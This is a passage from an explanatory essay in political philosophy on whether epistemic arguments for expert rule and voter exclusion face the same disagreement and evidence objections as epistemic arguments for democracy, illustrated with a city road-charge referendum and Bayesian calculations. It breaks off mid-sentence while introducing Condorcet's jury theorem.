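# Do epistemic arguments for elite rule and political exclusion face the same objections as epistemic arguments for democracy?

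## What are the epistemic arguments for democracy, for expert rule and for exclusion?

An epistemic argument defends a way of making political decisions at least partly on the ground that it tends to produce correct or good ones. Epistemic democrats argue this way for democracy. Other writers argue this way for rule by experts, or for withholding the vote from people who know too little to use it well. Critics of the democratic version have long objected that informed people still disagree after a vote, and that nobody can check most political decisions against an agreed answer. It is less clear whether the same objections apply to the arguments for expert rule and for excluding ignorant voters.

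Suppose a city is considering a daily charge on cars entering its centre. Residents disagree about whether the charge would clean the air, whether it would hurt the shops, and whether it is fair to people who drive in because they cannot afford to live near their work. Marta wants a referendum open to every adult, because she thinks the people who drive, breathe and trade in the city together know more than any committee does. Owen wants a panel of transport economists and air-quality scientists to decide. Ruth wants a referendum too, but only for residents who pass a short test on the city's finances and on how such charges have worked elsewhere. All three defend their proposals on the grounds that they would produce the right decision more often than the alternatives.

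### The shared form

Marta, Owen and Ruth are making one argument with a different name in the blank. Call any way of reaching a political decision a procedure, whether it is a popular vote, a parliament, an expert panel or a restricted electorate. The argument for procedure P then goes:

1. On questions like the road charge, some options are better than others by an independent standard, that is, a measure of whether a decision is right that does not depend on which procedure produced it.
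2. P picks the correct option more often than its rivals do.
3. A procedure with that advantage has, for that reason, a claim to decide.

So P has a claim to decide questions like the road charge. A procedure's reliability, *r*, is the probability that it picks the correct option. Marta holds that *r* is higher for the open referendum than for the panel, and Owen holds the reverse. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

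The word "independent" matters in the first step. If Marta defined the right policy as whatever the referendum chose, the referendum would have a reliability of 1 by definition, and she would have given no reason to favour it. Owen's argument would have the same problem if he defined the right policy as whatever experts recommend.

Peter (2016), in *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, observes that critics and advocates of democracy tend to disagree about whether it can reach correct decisions, but both base the legitimacy of political institutions on the quality of their outcomes. She calls this shared view epistemic instrumentalism. Siscoe (2023), in *Epistemic Democracy and the Truth Connection*, explains the reasoning behind it. If political decision-making aims at a result, such as just laws, then we can judge institutions by how often they achieve it.

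Peter also gives the clearest case for experts. A town is deciding whether to build a bridge. The decision depends only on whether the planned bridge is stable, and the town engineer, who can assess that, concludes that it is. A vote on the bridge's stability would be redundant, perhaps crazy. Some of the road-charge dispute looks like this, such as how much exhaust the charge would remove from the air, but the question of what the city owes its low-paid commuters does not.

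In *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*, Estlund and Landemore (2018) distinguish two claims a democrat may make: that democratic arrangements are more accurate than every alternative, or only that they are accurate enough to justify democracy given its other virtues. Suppose, with invented figures, that on questions of this sort the open referendum picks the right option 60 per cent of the time, Ruth's restricted referendum 65 per cent and Owen's panel 70 per cent. If the most reliable procedure should decide, Owen's panel should decide. If a procedure only has to beat a coin toss, all three pass, and Marta can add some further consideration, such as the equal standing of citizens. Owen and Ruth can rarely rely on the weaker claim, because the fact that new deciders would do well enough is hardly a reason to disenfranchise anyone. They have to claim that the new deciders would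 do better than the voters they replace.

People who know the right answer may still not enact it. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (Lippert-Rasmussen 2012) sets out the influential anti-democratic argument in four steps: political questions have true answers; only a small elite knows them; if there are such truths, those who know them should rule; therefore the elite should rule. The second step concerns what people know, whereas reliability concerns the decisions a procedure produces. A panel that knows which policy is best may still pick the one that suits its members. Estlund (2003) assumes for the sake of argument that some people are wiser than others and would do what they thought best for the community. He then objects to the third step, that those who know the truths should rule.

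### Cohen's three elements

The canonical statement of the democratic version comes from Joshua Cohen's 1986 essay "An Epistemic Conception of Democracy". Cohen was answering the political scientist William Riker, who had argued that voting results are too unstable and ambiguous to reveal any popular will. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, quotes the three elements that Cohen found in an epistemic view of voting:

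- an independent standard of correct decisions, meaning an account of justice or the common good that does not depend on current consensus or on how votes turn out;
- a cognitive account of voting, on which a vote expresses a belief about which policy is correct by that standard, as opposed to a personal preference;
- an account of decision making as the adjustment of beliefs, in which people revise their views partly because other people's beliefs are evidence about the correct answer.

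On this view Marta's neighbour, who would save money if the charge failed, should still vote for it if he believes it serves the common good. If he then learns that most of his neighbours disagree with him, he has some evidence that he is wrong about the charge. Cohen took the idea from Rousseau, who held that citizens who lose a vote in the assembly discover that they were mistaken about the general will.

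Cohen's list does not specify who votes. Nine economists who vote according to their beliefs about the common good and take each other's views seriously satisfy all three elements, and so do the residents who pass Ruth's test. The list supports democracy only with a further premise, that including everybody makes the result more reliable. For that premise Cohen turned to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about the accuracy of large majorities. He did not stay with the project for long, and Schwartzberg reports that even as he wrote the essay he had come to doubt that democracy is fundamentally about pooling opinions on an independent standard.

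### Plato, Aristotle and Mill

The argument for expert rule is much older than the theorem used to defend democracy. In *The Republic*, Plato has Socrates propose that philosophers become kings, or that kings acquire the spirit of philosophy. Socrates defends the proposal in Book VI with a story about a ship. The captain is tall and strong but somewhat deaf, short-sighted and poor at navigation. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has learned how, and they threaten anyone who says that steering can be taught. The true pilot studies the seasons, the sky, the stars and the winds, but the crew calls him a star-gazer and a good-for-nothing.

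Plato's story about the pilot is persuasive because it concerns navigation, where a wreck is fairly good evidence about who could steer. His philosophers instead know the truth about beauty, goodness and justice and order the laws by it. It is hard to say what would count as a comparable failure in their case. Plato also concedes that the people who most need the pilot cannot recognise him, which is awkward for his own argument.

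The passage that epistemic democrats like best is in Aristotle's *Politics*. Each of the many may be unimpressive alone, but together they may surpass the few best, as a feast to which many contribute can be better than a dinner that one person pays for. Some appreciate one part of a poem and some another, and between them they judge the whole. Schwartzberg warns against relying too heavily on the passage, because Aristotle may have been examining a common opinion without endorsing it, and there is ample evidence elsewhere that he preferred aristocracy. He doubted that the principle held for every group of people. He also raised the objection that experts judge better, since physicians should answer to physicians and people who know how to steer will choose the better pilot. He answered that makers are not always the best judges of what they make. The person who lives in a house may judge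 it better than the builder, and the guest may judge a dinner better than the cook.

The success of ancient Athens fits both the argument for democracy and the argument for exclusion. The historian Josiah Ober credits much of it to how the city organised its citizens' scattered knowledge. Each of ten tribes sent fifty men to a Council of 500, where people from different places worked together for a year and then went home with new contacts and information. But Athens shut women and slaves out of politics. Schwartzberg points out that a traditional Aristotelian could credit the city's good decisions to that exclusion, which would make Athens an argument for aristocracy. Ober regards the exclusion as a grave moral failing and possibly a loss of knowledge too, since the Athenians largely restricted slaves' testimony to what they extracted under torture.

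John Stuart Mill combined these positions. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, he wanted nearly universal suffrage and thought it necessary to good government, but he feared that an electorate made up mostly of manual labourers would bring "too low a standard of political intelligence". Schwartzberg describes several remedies he proposed. Mill would deny the vote to people who could not read, write or do sums. He would also deny it to people on parish relief, the local aid given to the poor, although receiving aid is not a test of knowledge. He would give extra votes to members of the educated professions, university graduates and people who passed an examination. He also wanted a specially trained few to shape legislation while the elected assembly criticised and controlled them.

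Mill expected schooling to make the literacy requirement unnecessary in time. But he saw no reason to think that inequality of intelligence would ever disappear, and he wanted the constitution to declare openly, through the extra votes, that the wiser deserve more influence. Many interpreters have nonetheless read plural voting as a temporary measure to ease the way to universal suffrage, but *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) disputes this. If the scheme was permanent, Mill was making a lasting claim about who decides well, and he needs the same sort of evidence for it as Marta does for hers.

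### Technocracy, epistocracy and exclusion

Owen proposes a technocracy, in which experts appointed for their technical knowledge of a subject decide policy. Their authority should be limited to that subject, so an air-quality scientist has no special standing on school budgets. Owen's proposal therefore depends heavily on whether anyone's expertise covers the whole of a question like the road charge, or only parts of it.

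Ruth proposes an epistocracy, in which formal political power depends on knowledge or competence, for example through weighted votes or a restricted franchise. Her electorate may still run to tens of thousands. She needs a test of general competence whose results track how well people vote, but she doesn't need to find the best transport economists in the country. Estlund, who coined the word "epistocracy", applies it more broadly to regimes in which the few "knowers" rule, which would include Plato's kings. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates a competence test for voters from the appointment of specialists.

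Under political exclusion, people who fail Ruth's test lose the vote, or their votes count for less, because somebody has judged them incompetent. The argument for exclusion doesn't depend on anyone being especially wise, since removing the worst-informed tenth of the city's voters might raise *r* even if nobody is. Democracies already keep children from voting on the ground that they are not competent, and the dispute is about extending this practice to adults.

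### Reasonable disagreement and the two constraints

Some disagreement about the road charge is simple factual error. A resident who thinks it will apply to bicycles can settle the matter by looking it up. Reasonable disagreement persists among informed people who reason competently and in good faith. Two residents may have read the same forecasts and still differ over how far to trust the models behind them, or over how much cleaner air is worth when a hospital porter on the night shift has to pay the charge. There may still be a right answer, and one of them may well be mistaken, but the other cannot demonstrate the mistake on grounds they share.

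Because people reasonably disagree, anyone who claims that a procedure is reliable faces two demands. The names used for them below are labels of convenience.

The **convergence constraint** requires a claim about a procedure's reliability to fit with the fact that reasonable people keep disagreeing after the procedure has produced a decision. If people know that a procedure is highly reliable, its verdict is strong evidence, and the losing side should move towards it. Goodin argues in *The paradox of persisting opposition* that if voters treat one another's votes as evidence and revise their beliefs as Bayesian rationality (the standard rule for updating probabilities) requires, even a fairly small majority should persuade the minority, and opposition should disappear.

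The **evidence constraint** requires that the grounds for a claim about reliability not presuppose a disputed view of which decisions are right. Owen cannot show that his panel is reliable by listing the road charges it has approved if the residents disagree about whether those charges were good policy. Ingham (2013), in *Disagreement and epistemic arguments for democracy*, compares this to a requirement in science, where a good justification of a research design does not assume the hypothesis it is meant to test.

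Each constraint raises a problem for one of Cohen's elements. An independent standard is of little use as evidence if people cannot agree on what meets it, and the appeal to the adjustment of beliefs is weakened if people do not adjust their beliefs. Ingham raises both worries when he asks whether epistemic democracy is compatible with the view that disagreement about laws and policies is a permanent feature of democratic politics. He asks only about democracy, but neither constraint is specific to it.

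### The parity claim

The parity claim is that the two constraints apply equally to arguments for democracy, arguments for elite rule and arguments that democracy decides badly. The simplest reason to believe it is that these arguments share a form. Let *d* be the panel's reliability minus the referendum's. Owen needs *d* to be positive and Marta needs it to be negative, so they disagree about its sign. If the evidence constraint bars Marta from using a past decision to show that *d* is negative, because reasonable people dispute whether the decision was right, it also bars Owen from using that decision to show that *d* is positive. A critic who says only that referendums go wrong most of the time is making a claim about the referendum's reliability, which is one of the two quantities in *d*, and so also needs to know which past results were wrong.

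This is only a presumption, because two arguments can share a form while one has better evidence. Owen may be able to point to traffic forecasts that came true, while Marta has no evidence that clear. The claim is also conditional, since it does not say that the constraints are sound. A reader who finds them too demanding can drop them, provided they drop them for everyone.

Others have made similar arguments. In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, Mulligan argues that objections to epistocracy based on the demand that political power be justifiable to all reasonable citizens would defeat democracy as well. His argument concerns the right to rule, while the parity claim concerns evidence of reliability, so either could be true without the other. *Political Disagreement and Minimal Epistocracy* discusses a worry closer to the evidence constraint, that controversy in the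 social sciences makes it very hard to say which facts voters ought to know, and therefore which voters know more of them. This worry raises the democrat's difficulty for Ruth's test.

The claim that the arguments are on a par is easily confused with the claim that the procedures perform equally well. The economist Arnold Kling has what he calls an indifference theorem, which the philosopher Jason Brennan, a leading defender of epistocracy, paraphrases. An ideal epistocracy would know which issues democracies decide better and would defer to democratic opinion on those. An ideal democracy would likewise defer to the knowledgeable, so under ideal conditions the two would perform equally well. The theorem sets *d* at zero, whereas the parity claim is compatible with any value of *d*. Owen's panel might be far more reliable than the referendum even if nobody can show this on grounds that the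 other side should accept.

The parity claim also allows that some people know more than others. The town engineer knows more about the bridge than the mayor does, and Owen's scientists know more about exhaust fumes than Marta does. Some residents surely have better judgement about the road charge as a whole, including whether it is fair. But it is hard for the city to identify those residents, because people who disagree about the charge will tend to disagree about who has better judgement too.

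## If a procedure is reliable, why do people go on disagreeing with it?

Suppose the city holds Marta's open referendum and the road charge passes. Ines, a hospital porter who drives in for night shifts, voted against the charge because she thought it unfair to low-paid workers, and she still does. But if Marta is right about how often referendums pick the correct option, the result is new evidence against Ines's view. The convergence constraint concerns what she should believe given that evidence.

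### Rousseau's outvoted citizen

Rousseau thought an outvoted citizen should conclude that she had been wrong. In Book IV of *The Social Contract*, he asks how citizens can be free when they have to obey laws they opposed. He answers that the assembly asks them whether a proposal conforms to the general will, which they all share as citizens, rather than whether they approve of it. Each citizen gives an opinion on that question by voting, and counting the votes gives the answer. When the other side wins, "this proves neither more nor less than that I was mistaken" (Standard Ebooks translation). Rousseau adds that if the citizen's own opinion had won, she would have achieved the opposite of what she really willed.

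"Proves" is too strong even on Rousseau's account. In *Book II, Chapter III*, which SparkNotes reproduces, he says that the general will is always right but the people's deliberations are not, because they are "often deceived". So a vote is fallible evidence of the general will. Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, points out that the outvoted citizen can also conclude that the others never addressed the question, perhaps because they voted for what suited them. If Ines has no such complaint, Rousseau expects her to give up her judgement as well as obey.

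Estlund contrasts this with John Rawls's claim in *A Theory of Justice* that citizens normally submit their conduct to democratic authority but "do not submit their judgment to it". Most people who lose a vote behave as Rawls describes, paying the charge but still thinking it wrong. Whether they can reasonably do both depends on how reliable they think the vote is.

### How far a result should move someone

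In the simplest case, there are two options and exactly one is correct. Before the result, a citizen gives probability *p* to the charge being the correct option. The referendum has reliability *r* whichever option is correct, and the citizen knows *r*.

The charge can win in two ways. It may be correct and the referendum may have picked it, which has probability *pr*. Or it may be incorrect and the referendum may have erred, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). Once the citizen learns that the charge has won, only these two possibilities remain. The probability that the charge is correct is therefore the share of the total that comes from the referendum getting it right:

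P(correct | chosen) = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))

This is Bayes' rule applied to a vote. Suppose Ines starts at 0.2, meaning she is 80 per cent confident the charge is a mistake. With *r* = 0.9, her new probability is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, so she should now think the charge is probably right. Her neighbour Paul, who supported the charge and started at 0.8, should move to about 0.97. With *r* = 0.55, Ines moves only to about 0.23.

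| Reliability *r* | Ines, starting at 0.20 | Paul, starting at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

There is a simple test for whether an opponent should change sides. She should do so when *r* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when the referendum is more reliable than she was confident. Ines was 80 per cent confident, so any reliability above 0.8 should bring her round. (Below one half the effect reverses and a result becomes evidence against the winning option, which matters for the claim that democracies decide badly.)

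The formula allows Ines and Paul to end up with different opinions. At *r* = 0.9 they are still some way apart, although they now lean the same way. An opponent who began at 0.05 would rise only to about 0.32 and could go on opposing the charge. So a little opposition can survive one highly reliable vote. But for anyone who still opposes the charge, confidence in her own judgement before the vote must have exceeded the procedure's reliability, and it would be surprising if nearly half a city could reasonably have been that confident.

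A real vote also has a margin. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List 2002) examines a formula of Condorcet's for the chance that a majority is right. That chance depends only on each voter's competence and the number of votes between the two sides, so the size of the electorate and the winning percentage make no further difference. If every voter independently has a 51 per cent chance of being right, each vote in the margin multiplies the odds in favour of the winning side by 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04. A 100-vote win for the charge would multiply the odds by about 55 and raise Ines's probability that the charge is right from 0.2 to 0.93. In a city where 100,000 people voted, that margin is a tenth of one per cent.

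This is how Goodin reaches the conclusion that small majorities ought to persuade the minority, which he calls "a jarring result". He finds no way to avoid it within the Bayesian model and looks for an explanation of continuing opposition in parts of the political process outside the model. However, the calculation depends heavily on voters judging independently, and a hundred voters who took their opinion from the same television report have not made a hundred separate judgements.

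The constraint can now be stated as a conflict between three claims:

1. The referendum is highly reliable.
2. Reasonable citizens know that it is.
3. After it has decided, large numbers of reasonable citizens go on thinking that it decided wrongly.

These claims cannot all be true at ordinary levels of confidence. The word "reasonable" is essential, because people who ignored evidence would go on disagreeing even with an infallible oracle, and their disagreement would not be evidence about its reliability. A democrat can also consistently keep the first claim and drop the second, since a procedure might be reliable without anyone recognising it. But then Marta cannot offer Ines the procedure's reliability as a reason to accept the result. Peter defines legitimate epistemic authority as a right to make claims that give other people sufficient reason for belief, and she includes reasons merely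 to lower one's confidence. By that definition, a referendum that gives Ines no reason to adjust her view has no epistemic authority over her.

So if people accepted that a procedure was highly reliable, we would expect them to agree with its results, but we don't see that agreement. Losing sides keep campaigning, and many of their members are neither ignorant nor dishonest. A weaker claim of reliability fits the facts better but gives people little reason to change their minds. At *r* = 0.55, the vote raises Ines's confidence in the charge by three percentage points, and the charge would have to win seven independent referendums in a row to bring her confidence above one half.

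Ingham, who raises this question about permanent disagreement, says epistemic democrats aim to show that democratic institutions tend to produce reasonable outcomes "in some qualified sense". The table shows how much depends on that qualification. His comparison with scientific research design can be taken further. A chemist who accepted a test as sound before she ran it has to give weight to the result when it goes against her. Ines is in the same position if she accepted beforehand that the referendum was reliable.

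### Deference and suspension

Egler (2023), in *The Suspension Problem for Epistemic Democracy*, distinguishes two challenges to epistemic arguments for democracy. The deference problem is the familiar one. If the majority is usually right, it seems that the minority should adopt the majority's view. Egler thinks that a structurally similar challenge, which he calls the suspension problem, is more serious. If democracy tends to produce correct decisions, people in the minority might have to suspend their political beliefs, even if they do not adopt the majority's.

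Egler reaches it through work on epistemic defeat. A consideration defeats a belief when it takes away the believer's justification for holding it. Someone who sees a wall that looks red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it loses her reason to think that the wall is red. She should stop having a view about its colour, since she hasn't learned that it is white either. A reliable vote might do something similar to Ines's belief that the charge is unfair.

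The table suggests one reason why suspension is harder to escape than deference. Marta might avoid the deference problem by claiming a reliability of only 0.7 or 0.8. Ines's confidence in the majority's view would then be between 0.37 and 0.5. That doesn't commit her to their view, but it is too close to even for her to go on believing firmly that the charge is a mistake. Marta has to lower her claim a good deal further to leave Ines's opposition more or less intact.

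Egler argues that this demand conflicts with self-government. In *Striking a Balance* (2025), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), he explains that suspending political beliefs may in turn require people to refrain from political life. If Ines no longer has a view about the charge, it's hard to see on what basis she would campaign for its repeal. The procedure would also get worse. Cohen's account of voting requires votes to express beliefs. If the losers of each referendum respond to its reliability by staying at home or copying the winners, the next vote on the same question will contain less independent judgement, and the city's referendums might gradually become less reliable.

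Egler also reports the philosopher Alex Worsnip's argument that people who form their beliefs responsibly can unfairly shift power to their opponents. If Ines's side takes the result seriously and moderates its demands, but Paul's side would have ignored a defeat, the next compromise will favour Paul's side because its members reasoned worse.

Egler tries to resolve this difficulty by treating democratic decision-making as a joint inquiry into what to do about a common problem. Scientists also inquire together, and they balance the search for truth against other considerations. They must not torture anyone to make a discovery, and the urgency of climate change may affect how much evidence they need to accept a theory. Egler thinks citizens likewise have to weigh truth-seeking against moral and practical concerns, and that good citizenship, understood this way, is compatible with responsible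 belief.

He offers this as a sketch, and it is more convincing about what dissenters may do than about what they may believe. A laboratory can sensibly ask one of its members to pursue a hypothesis that everyone there thinks unlikely. Ines could likewise campaign against the charge while thinking it is probably right, in case the majority has missed something. But people who oppose a law usually think it is wrong, and joint inquiry does not yet explain how they can reasonably go on thinking so.

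### Should citizens meet in the middle?

The political theorist Martin Ebeling accepts that outvoted citizens should move toward the majority's view. In *Is moral deference reasonably acceptable?* (2017), he argues that the problem of deference is inherent in epistemic conceptions of democracy. To trust the result, the minority needs a reason independent of the arguments for the majority's position. This is sensible, since Ines has already heard and rejected those arguments. Ebeling thinks disagreement itself can supply the reason.

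He draws on conciliationism, the view that people who disagree with someone equally knowledgeable and reliable (an "epistemic peer") should move towards that person's opinion. *Epistemology of disagreement, bias, and political deliberation* illustrates it with the philosopher David Christensen's example of two weather forecasters who have the same models and equally good records but give different chances of rain. Neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should revise their forecasts. On the rival "steadfast" view, a person may often keep her belief in such a case, because someone else's disagreement does not by itself show that she reasoned badly.

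Ebeling imagines five legislators who regard one another as equally good judges of a just rate of income tax. After long discussion they favour 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent. He thinks all five should move to 60, which is also the median legislator's position. He argues that democratic decisions tend to end up near the median, and so tend to match what reasonable peers would conclude if they took one another's disagreement seriously. The minority can then trust the result without accepting the majority's arguments.

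Mulligan, in *A Note on the Epistemology of Disagreement and Politics*, objects that voters are not peers. He cites figures that 38 per cent of the American electorate knew which party controlled the House of Representatives, while 17 per cent named the wrong one. Ebeling had argued that political parties narrow such gaps by doing much of their voters' thinking. Mulligan replies that this would show only that a voter's party is more likely to be right than she is, not that her fellow members are her equals. He imagines Eddie, an economist who votes Republican because he believes free markets promote the general welfare, and Fred, who does so because he wants the White House free of "traitorous Muslims". Eddie should not treat Fred's opinions as equal to his own if he knows how Fred forms them.

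Mulligan also doubts that conciliation leads to the median. Suppose a tax rate of 60 per cent would badly distort incentives, although higher and lower rates would not, and four of the legislators know this. The median is still 60, but the four would hardly settle on it. The outcome also depends on the order of the conversations. If the legislator who starts at 60 splits the difference with each of the others, beginning with the one at 40 and working upwards, she goes to 50, stays there, returns to 60 and finishes at 70. If she begins with the one at 80 and works downwards, she finishes at 50.

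The problem about order is less serious than it looks, because it comes from splitting the difference one person at a time, which gives the last speaker the most weight. With Bayes' rule, each independent opinion multiplies the odds, and the order doesn't matter. Mulligan himself suspects that a better theory of disagreement among many people would solve some of these puzzles. His example of the distorting tax rate is harder to answer, because it shows that people's favourite options can fail to reflect something that nearly all of them know.

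*Epistemology of disagreement, bias, and political deliberation* partly defends Ebeling's account of peerhood, which counts two people as peers if they regard each other as equally reliable, whether or not they are. This makes Mulligan's survey figures less damaging, but it lets people withdraw that status. Ebeling allows a liberal democrat to stop treating a committed Nazi as a peer, and as the paper notes in a footnote, this allows the Nazi to do the same. If people may stop treating each other as peers once their disagreements run deep enough, conciliation stops working in the disputes that last longest. Some of those disputes have no obvious midpoint, such as the one between people who think abortion is always permissible and people who think it never is. The paper also warns that conciliation would require a minority to change its views much more than the majority, and that the minority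 might become subject to other people's beliefs without having contributed its own.

The convergence constraint does not depend on peerhood, though. Suppose Eddie is right about such questions 80 per cent of the time and meets people who are right only 60 per cent of the time. If one of them disagrees with him, his confidence should fall from 0.80 to about 0.73. If four of them disagree, having judged independently, it should fall to about 0.44. Disagreement from weaker judges counts for nothing only if they do no better than chance. If most voters were like that, Marta would struggle to explain why the referendum was reliable. Mulligan's objection can excuse Ines from moving towards the majority, but taken that far it also undermines much of Marta's argument.

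### What dissenters can say

Ines might accept that referendums are reliable in general but doubt that this one was. Perhaps they do badly when the cost falls on a small group whose lives most voters know little about, such as people who work nights. This is a good reply because she could have made it before the vote, and Paul can assess it without first agreeing with her about the charge. She also only has to put the reliability of this vote below 0.8.

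Marta's claim now covers fewer questions. Many controversial laws fall heavily on some group, so the vote would carry least weight on the questions where people most want to know whether to trust it. And she cannot let dissenters exempt a decision without giving a reason of this kind, because then the vote's reliability would never oblige anyone to change their mind. Estlund extends Ines's doubt to every vote. Anyone who thinks that majorities are nearly infallible must also think that voters are, on average, better than random. He argues that an outvoted citizen has no more solid basis for that belief about voters than for her own judgement that the outcome is morally mistaken. If he is right, the supporters of the charge have no more solid basis for it either, so Ines may keep her opinion, but Paul can no longer cite the result as good evidence for his.

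Another reply, that reliability holds only on average and so implies nothing about the road charge in particular, is mistaken as it stands. A patient who knows that a test is right nine times in ten, and knows nothing unusual about her own case, should treat her result as 90 per cent reliable. Likewise, Ines should use the average unless she knows something that sets the road charge apart from other questions. If she does, she is back to doubting the reliability of this particular vote.

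The reply works better as a case for claiming only moderate reliability. Estlund argues that a large electorate can be moderately reliable because voters' competence may vary between questions, even though under the assumptions of Condorcet's theorem a large majority is almost always right if voters are slightly better than chance. Suppose competence is 0.51 on six questions in ten and 0.40 on the others. The average voter is then right with probability 0.466, worse than a coin toss, but the majority is right on about six questions in ten. At *r* = 0.6, Ines's confidence in the charge rises from 0.20 to 0.27, so she can go on believing that it is wrong.

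This fits Estlund's own view, epistemic proceduralism, on which a decision can bind citizens even when it is incorrect. The procedure must be fair, and people must be able to defend it, in terms acceptable to all reasonable citizens, as the most accurate of those that beat chance. Ines has to pay the charge, but she may still think the referendum got it wrong. Ebeling is right that even this view gives her some reason to revise her belief toward the result, because any reliability above one half does, but a shift of seven points is much less than deference would require.

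Marta loses much of her case against the alternatives. Estlund considers an arrangement he calls Queen for a Day, in which a lottery picks one citizen to make each decision. If most citizens are better than random, their decisions will be too. He knows of no strong moral argument against it as compared with ordinary voting, and the choice between them may depend on which performs better. A democrat who claimed only modest reliability, to accommodate disagreement, would therefore still have to claim that voting performs better than the lottery, and better than Owen's panel.

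A more radical reply is that a reliable result should change people's beliefs about facts but need not change their moral judgements. Estlund imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral statement on it, and exactly 999 of the statements are true. Someone cuts the deck and turns up the statement that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible, a question on which she has no firm opinion. Estlund thinks it isn't clear that she now has a very good reason to accept the statement. She might say that it is almost certainly correct but that she is still not prepared to share that judgement. He grants that this attitude doesn't seem to make sense for factual statements.

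The example does show that the card gives her no understanding of why assisted suicide would be permissible, and such understanding may be part of what people want from a moral opinion. But if she really thinks the statement is almost certainly true, it is odd to say she disagrees with it. Ines, by contrast, says that the charge is unfair, not that it is probably fair even though she can't see why.

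*Rationalizing Persisting Opposition* draws a similar line without relying on cards. It argues that majority rule is rational because majorities have epistemic power over shared facts, but that opposition can rationally persist because this power doesn't extend to evaluations. This fits the road charge well, since Ines might defer to the vote about whether the charge will clean the air and still reject its verdict on what the city owes night-shift workers. The distinction is a problem for epistemic democrats, however, because the disputes that outlast a vote are often about fairness. The referendum is left with authority mainly over facts, where experts have the strongest rival claim. Peter's "authority dilemma" applies here. If somebody already has the standing to say which decision is correct, an epistemic argument favours following that person, and the case for a vote has to rest on something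 else.

Finally, Ines might count the result as evidence against the referendum's reliability, because it approved a charge she was fairly sure was wrong. This is rational if she was unsure of *r* to begin with. Suppose she thought the referendum was equally likely to be right 90% of the time or only half the time, so that her estimate of *r* was 0.70. When the charge wins, her probability that the referendum is right 90% of the time falls from one half to about one third, and her estimate of *r* falls to 0.64.

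However, the lower estimate gives her no further reason to discount this result, because Bayes' rule already accounts for it. She should still move from 0.20 to 0.37, as she would if she had known that *r* was 0.7. But after three such defeats on separate questions, her estimate of *r* would be down to about 0.55, and further results would hardly change her views.

Paul started with the same estimate of the referendum, but the vote went the way he favoured, so his figure rises from 0.70 to 0.74. He and Ines have watched the same vote and now disagree about the referendum as well as the charge, and neither has made a mistake. The count won't settle their disagreement. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Democratic Majorities*, show that under the standard assumptions of Condorcet's theorem, a 60–40 result implies that the average voter's chance of being right was either 0.60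 or 0.40, so in a large electorate the majority was almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong. Paul will choose the higher figure because he thinks the charge is fair, and Ines will choose the lower one because she thinks it isn't.

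## How can a procedure be shown reliable when the right decisions are disputed?

Ines and Paul drew opposite lessons about the referendum from a single result, and more results would not bring them much closer. Suppose a hundred similar cities vote on a road charge and sixty approve it. Let *s* be the share of cities that approve, here 0.6, and *q* the share of cities in which a charge really is the right policy. If referendums are right with probability *r* whichever option is correct, then over many cities

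*s* = *rq* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)

The first term covers the cities that were right to approve a charge, and the second covers those that approved one by mistake. Anyone can look up *s*, but the other two quantities are unknown, and one equation is not enough to determine both. The referendums were right nine times in ten if a charge was right in 62.5 per cent of the cities, but only three times in ten if it was right in a quarter of them. Paul will again prefer the higher figure and Ines the lower one.

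Marta can finish the calculation privately, rating the referendums by her own view of where a road charge was right and working out *r* from that. Under the evidence constraint, she can't use the result in an argument with people who disagree with her about road charges.

Marta can still use a good deal of evidence under this constraint. If instruments recorded cleaner air after a charge began, she can say so, even to a resident who rejects the readings, because rejecting them is not reasonable disagreement. But she can't conclude from the cleaner air that the city decided rightly while reasonable people dispute whether it was worth what the charge cost Ines.

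### Thermometers and elections

In *Does this democracy work?*, Williams (2025) compares this difficulty to one in the history of chemistry. A chemist needs an accurate thermometer to measure the temperature of some water, but she needs to know the water's temperature to check the thermometer. Philosophers of science call this the fundamental problem of measurement. It arises when scientists cannot independently determine either the quantity or the instrument's accuracy.

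Williams argues that epistemic democrats face the same circularity, which he calls the fundamental problem of evaluation. They need to know that an election was reliable before they can conclude that its result was correct from the standpoint of justice, but to check that it was reliable, they need to know whether the result was correct. He asks whether anyone can tell how well a particular democracy performed on a particular occasion, such as Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. He doesn't deny that there are correct answers, and he leaves aside whether voters could ever become competent enough.

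Chemists trust their thermometers, so they must have found some way to solve this problem. Williams considers three kinds of solution. The "procedure-first" solution is to establish that the instrument is good and then believe its readings. The "outcomes-first" solution is to start from some known values and test the instrument against them. The "coherentist" solution is to start with fallible beliefs about both the instrument and the values, and correct each in light of the other. According to Williams, epistemic democrats typically take the procedure-first approach, while philosophers of science typically reject it and prefer the coherentist one.

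The crudest procedure-first solution defines the temperature as whatever the thermometer reads. Williams rejects it because scientists have repeatedly replaced their instruments with more accurate ones, which would be impossible if the instruments were right by definition. Epistemic democrats likewise refuse to define the right policy as whatever wins the vote. They need to judge a vote without looking at its result, and they usually do this by judging its inputs.

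### Judging the voters instead of the results

People often judge a vote by its inputs. A resident who is delighted that the charge passed may still complain that ballots went missing, and one who hates the charge may admit that the campaign was honest. Condorcet's jury theorem turns this habit into an argument about reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a majority vote between two options, one of them correct, under two conditions:

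- **Competence:** each voter has the same probability of choosing the correct option, and that probability is above one half.
- **Independence:** one voter's being right makes it neither more nor less likely that another voter is right.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting odd numbers only, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. Each vote is like a toss of a coin weighted slightly towards the truth, and the more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most of them land on the favoured side. Williams lists sincerity as a further condition, meaning that people vote on their judgement about justice rather than for their own advantage.

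The theorem appeals to epistemic democrats because it does not depend on which option is correct. Marta could apparently show that the referendum was reliable without arguing about the charge at all. But she has to know which column of this table her city is in:

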